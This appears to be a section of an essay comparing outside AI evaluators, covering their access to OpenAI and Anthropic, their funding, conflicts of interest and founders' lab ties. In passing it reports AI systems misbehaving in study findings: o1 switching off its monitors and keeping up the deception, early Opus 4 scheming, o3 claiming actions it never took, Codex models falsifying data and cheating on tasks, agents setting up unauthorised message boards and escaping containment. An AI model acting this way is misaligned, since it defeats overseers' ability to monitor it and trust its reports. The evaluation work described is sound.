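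METR's report was still more revealing than OpenAI's own. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a post on his widely read AI blog, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and disappointed him, whereas METR's shocked him. He also criticized OpenAI's lack of reflection on its decisions and safety culture. METR couldn't make up for that because its agreement didn't cover those subjects.

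In an online discussion of the report, one reader blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the terms, saying OpenAI had imposed tight restrictions and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted evaluators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Five weeks after METR's report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It didn't identify the organisation or the information.

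The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. Korbak said the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

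OpenAI disputes this. It said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust and said its work requires a high degree of trust.

The two accounts could both be at least partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something the company's rules don't allow. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against someone whose candour has become inconvenient. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without seeing the messages and the rules, which neither side has published.

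The case offers little evidence about the founders' ties. Nothing published suggests that Korbak knew Barnes or Christiano, or that METR learned anything through an old friendship. By Korbak's account, the contact was part of an official assignment. The case does show what an employee may risk by speaking frankly to an evaluator, whether or not they are friends.

METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers in the summer. Several of them said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period that METR had permission to investigate. METR included these remarks in a footnote. OpenAI had already disclosed earlier boards in a conference talk, but the remarks show how conversations with staff can give an evaluator information beyond the files it receives.

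The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, staff will volunteer less in interviews, and the detection probability *d* will fall for every evaluator that works at OpenAI. Personal ties could then become more useful to an evaluator, because a nervous employee is more likely to confide in someone they already trust. Those ties would also become more dangerous for the employee, because a company can more easily describe a private message to a friend as a leak than an answer in a scheduled interview.

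Information from a friend may also be hard for an evaluator to use. Publishing it, or asking the company to confirm it, could expose the friend. METR would then know about a problem it could not report, which raises *d* but not the reporting probability *r*.

Formal permission for staff to answer an evaluator's questions would be safer than relying on friendships. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a lab and an evaluator agree in advance on access, the handling of information and legal protections. A written promise that staff can answer questions without breaking any rule would most help an evaluator with no friends at the company.

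OpenAI doesn't appear to have punished METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. So far, the dispute is known to have harmed the employees but not METR.

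### Anthropic's commitment and its terms for METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Gyges quotes him proposing that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "(such as METR)" ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

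Sam Altman of OpenAI later made a similar commitment, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started receiving this access. The six METR employees with workspace at Anthropic could also use its internal tools. Anthropic gave up the power to veto their findings, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* for the French technology site Clubic. The company kept the right to require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

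Anthropic made a real concession by giving up the veto, as METR had asked in March. It still held a veto over a review that METR published five days after the October announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had begun the review under the old terms and saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and they made minor changes after its feedback but did not alter any conclusion.

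Barnes, METR's founder, co-wrote that review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's position as questioning the methods behind Anthropic's report while affirming that the risk was low. METR had taken the same position on automated research in May. Barnes's involvement does not seem to have made METR noticeably gentler or harsher than usual, although one short review can't settle that.

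### Whether METR resembles a bank examiner

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The comparison accurately describes where METR's staff work, but their powers differ substantially from those of the federal examiners of American national banks.

| | Federal examiner at a national bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
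|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it |
| Whether the company can end the arrangement | No | Yes |
| How they question staff | Under oath if necessary | With the staff's cooperation |
| What they compare the company with | Banking law and capital rules | Mostly the company's own claims and policies |
| What can follow a serious finding | Orders, fines or the removal of managers | A critical report |
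| Who reads the findings | The bank and its regulator, in confidence | The public, after redactions |

Gyges emphasizes the second row, arguing that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This is legally correct. In practice, Anthropic would now find it embarrassing to send METR away, because its chief executive has publicly promised continuing access and urged competitors to offer the same. Embarrassment is a weaker restraint than a statute, and it would be weakest in an emergency, when a company might put other priorities ahead of its reputation for openness.

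METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can tell customers, journalists and legislators what it found. Examiners' reports are largely confidential, so the public relies on the regulator to act on them. Because METR can't order anyone to do anything, publication is its only power, and a redaction right is a much more serious limit for it than for an examiner.

The comparison also assumes that METR has something definite to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written in a personal capacity by one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Training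 may simply have taught a model to do well on existing tests.

If Cotra is right, METR's staff must use far more discretion than bank examiners do. That leaves more room for their loyalties to affect their conclusions, so their personal ties deserve more attention than an examiner's, even though resident bank examiners also work for years beside the people they supervise. Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence itself, so that readers don't have to rely on anyone's private judgement.

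### What METR reported from inside Anthropic

The first results of METR's high-access work at Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. That is about 27 weeks of one person's time, compared with less than four weeks at OpenAI, where the three investigators spent a combined 18 working days on site.

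METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

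METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It published two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies might have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The second is more flattering to Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

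Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other companies speed up their own AI development. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

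That is a respectable reason, since a report that sped up the whole industry would add to METR's own worries. But a right to remove any non-public information isn't narrow. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its October terms, which may explain the difference. Later reports will show whether the redactions become narrower in practice.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Moore and colleagues found that people's roles bias them on this kind of ambiguous question. The evaluators had also spent weeks among Anthropic's staff, and no outsider could repeat their analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to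 EconoTimes.

METR did use its access to say something Anthropic had not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

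The distinction matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR needed access to the private report to point out the difference between what Anthropic believed and what it told the public, and an evaluator that most wanted to stay welcome could have kept quiet about it.

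The estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast is a less convincing test of METR's courage, because Anthropic had less reason to resist it than the criticism of its August report. The estimate alarms people who fear losing control of AI, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to expect dramatic changes sooner. But it may look like good news to investors, and Anthropic had filed in October to sell shares to the public.

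### What opened the door

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that Barnes's or Christiano's career influenced its decision to let METR work inside the company. Anthropic gives expertise and independence as its criteria and mentions several reviews METR had done over the past year. Anthropic had recent experience of METR's work when METR's employee arrived in March, because METR had already reviewed one of the company's sabotage reports and was reviewing another.

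At OpenAI, the break-in seems to have been the deciding factor. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called it a warning shot, and OpenAI needed an account of it that outsiders would believe. METR also had a method ready. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, it published a description of how independent researchers could investigate such an incident. Six of the seven questions OpenAI accepted closely resemble questions in that description. The two organisations had probably been negotiating for some time, so the publication may have resulted from their talks as much as it prompted them.

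Barnes wasn't one of the investigators. One of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, ARC's founder, but nothing published suggests that OpenAI picked METR because of that connection.

The timing of METR's access also counts against the idea that old friendships were the main cause. If they were, the labs should have given the most access soon after the founders left. In 2023, OpenAI gave METR's predecessor neither the final version of GPT-4 nor the ability to fine-tune it. METR got its best access in 2026, years after Barnes and Christiano had left OpenAI. By then, METR had published many evaluations, and AI agents had caused serious incidents. The labs may have become more open to outsiders in general over those years, so the pattern is only suggestive.

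Personal history could still have mattered at Anthropic. Neither founder had a staff job there, but Amodei worked at OpenAI at the same time as Christiano and once shared a house with him. Amodei may have thought of METR as an example of an evaluator for his essay because he had known people connected with it for years. He would also have thought of it because it had just spent a week inside OpenAI and had repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports.

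The founders' background more plausibly explains METR's first opportunity than its latest ones. OpenAI let the team test GPT-4 when the team had no public record of evaluating models and two former OpenAI alignment researchers were leading the work. OpenAI has not explained that choice, but the team had little to offer besides their reputations. That test began the record that Anthropic and OpenAI could point to in 2026. An evaluator whose founders nobody at the labs knew might have needed several more years, or a different kind of sponsor, to build such a record.

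## How evaluators founded from outside the labs compare

If METR gained a lasting advantage from its founders' reputations at OpenAI, and not just its first chance to test a model, then evaluators whose founders never worked at a lab should have less access or worse terms. Six organisations allow a rough comparison: Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, Goodfire, the consulting firm Accenture and the British government's AI Security Institute (the UK institute). However, several of them have founders or leaders who came from the labs.

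### Which founders came from outside

Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them. It has existed since May 2023, according to Apollo Research (2024), so it is about as old as METR. Its co-founder and chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, came from a machine learning doctorate at the University of Tübingen and hadn't worked at a frontier lab.

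SecureBio, co-founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, studies whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Accenture does its evaluation work through Faculty, a British AI company it bought in 2026 that was co-founded by the physicist Marc Warner. Neither Esvelt nor Warner came from a frontier lab.

Transluce is harder to classify. It is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how models behave, and it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. One of its founders, Sarah Schwettmann, came from MIT. The other, Jacob Steinhardt, is a Berkeley professor who did research at OpenAI between his doctorate and his professorship. Transluce is therefore insider-founded by the definition applied to METR, but Steinhardt was at OpenAI only briefly, and Barnes's job there was much closer to what she does now.

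Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Two of its founders came from a recruitment start-up and the third, Tom McGrath, from Google DeepMind. McGrath may have friends at Google, but his career gives OpenAI no particular reason to trust him.

The British government set up the UK institute in 2023, at first as a task force. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell such holdings when he took the post. The institute then recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to lead its research, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Irving had written a well-known paper at OpenAI with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Although no lab employee founded the institute, people from the same small circle as ARC and METR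 were soon leading its scientific work.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a second clear case of insider founding. Miles Brundage started it after leaving OpenAI in October 2024, where he had advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI. The comparison with METR is imperfect because AVERI designs and promotes audits but doesn't test models itself. Still, Brundage led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods that would restrict people with careers like his. Former insiders evidently don't always write lenient rules for people like themselves, although the same paper allows recent lab employees to work as subcontractors.

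If we count METR and AVERI, four of the eight organisations have a founder from a frontier lab and four don't.

### Who pays them

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though the labs supply access and tokens. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair payment, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It presents this as the best arrangement until the field develops something better.

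Apollo's position is defensible. An evaluator funded by donations depends on its donors, and critics of METR complain that some of its donors have stakes in Anthropic. A fee for a defined piece of work is at least easy to see. But a lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator is much like the Gujarat plants before the reform, when auditors reported false readings to keep their clients. Apollo's founders have no career at OpenAI to make them sympathetic to it, but OpenAI can be Apollo's customer and cannot be METR's.

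Apollo limits the danger with several rules. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments outside its evaluation contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation has to stay out of its evaluation. This is stricter than requiring disclosure, and it would exclude an employee who held shares in OpenAI. It might not exclude one who was discussing a job there, as a METR evaluator did with Anthropic, because a hoped-for salary may not count as a financial interest. Apollo's published rules don't mention friendships or past employment.

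OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credits for using its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on an assessment's results. Evaluators can therefore largely choose whether to be paid, and those with similar founders can choose differently.

AVERI and METR were both founded by insiders, but they differ on whose donations they accept. METR bans donations from employees of AI companies, while Fortune reported that AVERI had accepted some from current and former lab employees below executive level. Brundage thought such people want more accountability, which may well be true of those who give. METR's rule is easier for an outsider to trust because nobody has to judge a donor's motives.

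The largest payments go to Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share is about 14 times the $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. It acknowledged in the same announcement that money from a common pool or a government would be better, but said neither existed yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

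Accenture also has more Claude Code users than any other Anthropic customer. It advises businesses and governments on how to use AI, so it would have to explain a damaging report about Claude to its own clients. But a firm that relies on a product has a strong reason to find out whether it is safe. It might prefer to find out privately, though, and fix its own systems before anyone else hears.

Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole easily meets that standard, since a fifth of Anthropic's $1 billion, or $200 million, would be about 0.3 per cent of its yearly revenue of around $70 billion. The people at Faculty who do the work may depend on Anthropic much more. Their budget, promotions and reputation could depend on keeping that one client, even if losing it would barely affect the parent company.

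Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and The Information has since reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners could still sell later, and a blunt report about OpenAI might put off a buyer. METR's staff have no shares to sell, so they don't face this temptation.

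The table sets out these arrangements and the access that each organisation has obtained.

| Organisation | Founders' background | Who pays | Labs as customers or investors | Rules on conflicts of interest | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI and DeepMind | Donors; labs give free tokens | Neither | Own policy, with a reasonable-outsider test | Employee-like access at Anthropic | METR decides; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
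| AVERI | OpenAI | Donors, including some lab employees | Neither | Proposes conflict registers and cooling-off periods for auditors | None, since it designs audits | AVERI decides |
| Apollo | University research | Clients, at market rates | Customers | No pay tied to results; staff with a financial interest step aside | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | Apollo decides; OpenAI can request redactions |
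| Transluce | MIT and Berkeley, with a spell at OpenAI | OpenAI pays only for computing in the pilot | Neither, in the pilot | Own policy, and AEF-1 | Six weeks inside OpenAI | Transluce decides, but can't publish on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | A start-up and Google DeepMind | Investors and customers | Anthropic invested; OpenAI considered buying it | OpenAI's protocols for the pilot | The internals of OpenAI's models | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |
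| SecureBio | Biology at MIT | Donors; OpenAI offers all assessors pay | Potential customers | Anthropic's criteria for evaluators | Models before release | More limited than METR's at Anthropic |
| Accenture | Physics and consulting | Anthropic, for this work | Customer and supplier of Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria for evaluators | Work inside Anthropic, with less access than METR | More limited than METR's at Anthropic |
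| UK institute | Government and investment | British taxpayers | Neither | Civil service rules | Models before release | Its own reports and the labs' |

### Four agreements with OpenAI in one month

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, then published the principles it wanted evaluators to follow. Constantin explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI wanted several evaluators to examine different parts of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages an activity's risks. It also wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them.

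In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements are the closest thing to a matched comparison, because one lab negotiated with all four at about the same time and under common protocols. The protocols cover conversations with staff, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assignments were as follows:

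- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which the company trains a model by rewarding its successes. It can take samples from versions saved during training and study records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. The two have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Apollo will send six people for four months to check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
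- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests with which OpenAI looks for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour after the main part of training.
- Goodfire will use its own software to study models' internals and help monitor and debug training.

METR is assigned to OpenAI's largest training run, which is probably among the company's most sensitive projects, and can set its own priorities within it. This freedom is important because a company that picks an evaluator's questions can steer it away from the worst problems. But OpenAI chose the run, and the agreement limits METR's access and resources.

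Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is at least as substantial as METR's at Anthropic. If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will do about 24 months of work in total, nearly four times what METR's staff put into their autumn assessment inside Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assignment that covers OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models, which is broader than METR's first task. Apollo's researchers will see unreleased models, training data and records of OpenAI's attempts to correct bad behaviour, and can speak to staff who can explain them.

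Transluce got the narrowest access of the three nonprofit or research-focused evaluators, although Steinhardt had once worked at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and read models' raw reasoning, but they can't publish any results about internal-only models. If they find a serious danger in one, they can tell OpenAI but not the public. However willing its staff are to speak out, Transluce's *r* for those findings, in the notation used earlier, is zero.

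Transluce won some protections. It takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which it can appeal directly in a dispute. Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR, now sits on that board. If METR's agreement contains the same right of appeal, he could be among the directors who hear a dispute between METR and OpenAI. He could step aside, but an evaluator without that history has no such connection to worry about or benefit from.

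Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and it is hard to see it as an audit. This kind of arrangement may do a lot for safety by making it more likely that someone at OpenAI hears of a problem, but it does less to tell the public whether OpenAI dealt with it.

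The terms for publishing what employees say are especially relevant to former insiders. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Employees also need approval to speak with Apollo about substantive matters. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI first, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

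These rules reduce what an evaluator gains from friendships inside the company. METR's terms probably resemble Apollo's, since OpenAI's common protocols cover employee discussions and formal confirmation. If so, and a former colleague told a friend at METR something useful, METR could not simply publish it. It could still use the tip to decide where to look, and might then find the evidence in the records that OpenAI had agreed to share.

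Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal chat system. She said employee interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

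The best evidence that having an insider founder helped METR at OpenAI is its freedom to set priorities within an important training run and the prospect of a second assignment. But Apollo, the only one of the four without a founder from a frontier lab, got more staff time than METR had at Anthropic and a broader subject than METR's, while Transluce got less than either despite Steinhardt's history. The four also asked for different things. A small nonprofit may have wanted only six weeks, and Goodfire had software to offer.

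Previous work with OpenAI explains the pattern better. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident and tested OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo had done several joint studies with the company, including a test of training meant to prevent scheming. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and has agreed in principle to a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Comparing four evaluators can't settle much. Even if founders' careers made no difference, the one outsider would rank first by chance a quarter of the time. It also isn't striking that three of the four have a founder from a lab. If half of all suitable evaluators had one and OpenAI ignored this when choosing, at least three of the four it chose would have one about 31 per cent of the time. A bigger limitation is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which evaluators it turned away.

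METR and Apollo also had similar standing in the earlier record. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named both among the outside groups that tested its models, and said that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and final release candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), however, says that evaluators often saw only the final version shortly before release. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI was describing access to one model and Apollo was describing the field.

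OpenAI also reviewed and approved what both organisations published. It cited METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 as examples. In excerpts from its contracts, OpenAI calls the evaluator a "Supplier" and treats the evaluator's own work as confidential if it comes from a model that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given METR, whose founder used to work there, more freedom to publish than it gave Apollo.

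### How Anthropic treats METR, SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic distinguishes METR from other evaluators more than OpenAI does. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR's embedded team. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

One would expect this if METR's connections mattered. Karnofsky once advised METR and now works at Anthropic. Amodei has known Christiano for years and singled out METR by name in the essay that promised the access. Outsiders founded the two evaluators with weaker terms.

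However, differences between their work and METR's could explain much of the gap. SecureBio's tests deal with dangerous biology, and a report showing exactly how a model helps with a difficult step in making a virus might help someone make it. A cautious company would therefore restrict what even its most trusted biologist published. METR mostly studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, and it can publish much of that work without the same danger. Anthropic also already knew METR's work from several earlier reviews.

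Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, before METR's team began its work under the new terms. It said Accenture's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions as the company made them and speak directly to staff. Accenture's eventual terms fall short of METR's. Anthropic may trust METR more, but Accenture is also a greater risk to commercial secrets, because it is a large company that serves many of Anthropic's competitors and customers, while METR is a nonprofit with about 35 employees.

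The contrast runs counter to the usual complaint about METR. Of Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the closest personal history with the company and the strongest right to publish, while the one whose founders came from furthest away receives the company's money. Readers who care mainly about friendship would worry more about METR, while those who think a client's payment has a greater effect than a founder's old friends would worry more about Accenture. Field data on auditors gives some support to the second view.

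### Findings the labs would rather not have had

Terms and policies show what an evaluator could publish. Apollo, Transluce and the UK institute have each produced results that a lab had reason to dislike.

Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 by giving it a goal and letting it find documents that put the goal in doubt. When the documents described a system for monitoring the model, o1 tried to switch the system off in about 5 per cent of cases. After scheming in these tests, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions. OpenAI included Apollo's findings in its safety report on o1 and released the model. The release didn't go against Apollo's advice, because Apollo had judged that o1 probably wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

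Apollo gave Anthropic blunter advice the following year. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that it advised against releasing the model, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. None of METR's published reviews contains a recommendation as strong, though METR has mostly examined finished models and written arguments, and the early version of Opus 4 was unusually easy to fault.

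Transluce also tested a pre-release version of o3. In April 2025 it reported that the model often claimed to have taken actions that it could not have taken, and defended those claims when challenged. In 71 conversations, o3 claimed to have done calculations on a laptop outside the chat. OpenAI told reporters that it was still researching how to reduce false statements and was working to make its models more reliable. It didn't dispute the finding or announce a specific fix. Neil Chowdhury, one of the Transluce researchers who reported the problem, had worked at OpenAI, so a former insider helped produce a finding that embarrassed his old employer.

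The UK institute has repeatedly broken the protections that are supposed to stop models from helping with biological weapons. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of ways around them. OpenAI said it responded by changing its product, its enforcement of its rules and the training of the classifiers that screen conversations. That December the institute reported that it had found general-purpose ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Breaking one model took ten minutes of expert work, while breaking another released six months later took more than seven hours. The institute didn't name the companies, which spared them embarrassment much as METR's report on four labs at once did.

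The UK institute still depends partly on the labs' cooperation, despite its state backing. In late 2024 it and its US counterpart each ran their own tests on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, as it did with METR. The UK institute doesn't have to raise money from donors or customers, but ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a quarrel with one of them.

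METR and Apollo Research have sometimes reported on the same model. In November 2025 they published findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a day of each other. Apollo found that the model sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied what it had done, but concluded that it was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. METR found that the model cheated on some tasks and also concluded that the risk was low.

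Apollo has no founder from a lab, yet its verdict on this model followed the same pattern as METR's, listing faults and then accepting a reassuring conclusion. Barnes's career therefore isn't needed to explain the pattern, though critics could read it in METR's case as leniency towards old friends. Both evaluators could be right that the model was unreliable but not very dangerous. The pattern could also reflect a habit they share, or the fact that OpenAI had to approve what each published.

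### What else differs between these evaluators

METR and Apollo differ in much more than their founders. METR is in Berkeley and takes donations, while Apollo is in London, charges for its work and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. If Apollo wrote a harsher report on OpenAI's monitoring than METR did, the reason might be that its founders had no old colleagues there, or that Apollo benefits when customers worry about monitoring. A softer report would be just as hard to interpret, because Apollo might want OpenAI to hire it again.

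Commercial products also complicate the other comparisons. Goodfire analyses OpenAI's models with the platform it sells, so a successful pilot would be good advertising. Transluce has a tool called Docent for studying what AI agents do. METR has no comparable product to promote, so it lacks one motive that several of the outsiders have.

An evaluator's chance of finding a problem probably depends more on its specialism than on who founded it. SecureBio helped write a test on practical problems in virology. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent on the test. Writing the questions required experience of working with viruses, and a career at OpenAI would have been little help. Experience of training large models would be much more useful for studying how training rewards can teach a model to hide its aims. An insider-founded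 evaluator may therefore have a higher *d* for loss of control and a lower *d* for biology.

An evaluator's age matters because evaluators build trust by doing acceptable work. METR and Apollo both started in or before 2023 and got the two largest assignments at OpenAI, while Transluce started in 2024 and got a smaller one. Three organisations are too few to prove that age was the cause, but the size of their assignments fits their age better than it fits their founders' careers.

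Redwood Research is the evaluator most like METR among those whose founders came from outside the labs. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. Buck Shlegeris, its co-founder and chief executive, came from another AI safety nonprofit and had not worked at a frontier lab. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, got employee-level access to Anthropic's models and later helped lead the investigation at OpenAI. This is strong evidence that an evaluator doesn't need a founder who worked at a lab to gain access to one.

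Redwood also shows that founders' careers reveal little about an evaluator's social ties. Christiano and Karnofsky, whose ties to the labs have caused METR the most trouble, both served on Redwood's early board. Redwood therefore had closer formal links to them than most evaluators did, and it formed those links by working on the same problems in the same city.

### How outsiders acquire ties to the labs

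Even evaluators founded outside the labs' professional circle tend to become part of it. Apollo started in London with a chief executive from a German university. By 2026 it had produced three joint studies with OpenAI: on training against scheming, on how models behave when they detect that they are being observed, and on models that put graders' preferences above users'. Such work takes months of shared drafts and discussions.

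The US National Science Foundation considers it a conflict of interest to review a proposal by someone with whom the reviewer wrote a paper in the previous 48 months. Under a similar rule, Apollo staff who recently wrote papers with OpenAI researchers could not take part in assessing those researchers. Barnes's old job at OpenAI would fall outside the 48 months, so the staff at Apollo, the evaluator founded by outsiders, would have the more recent conflict.

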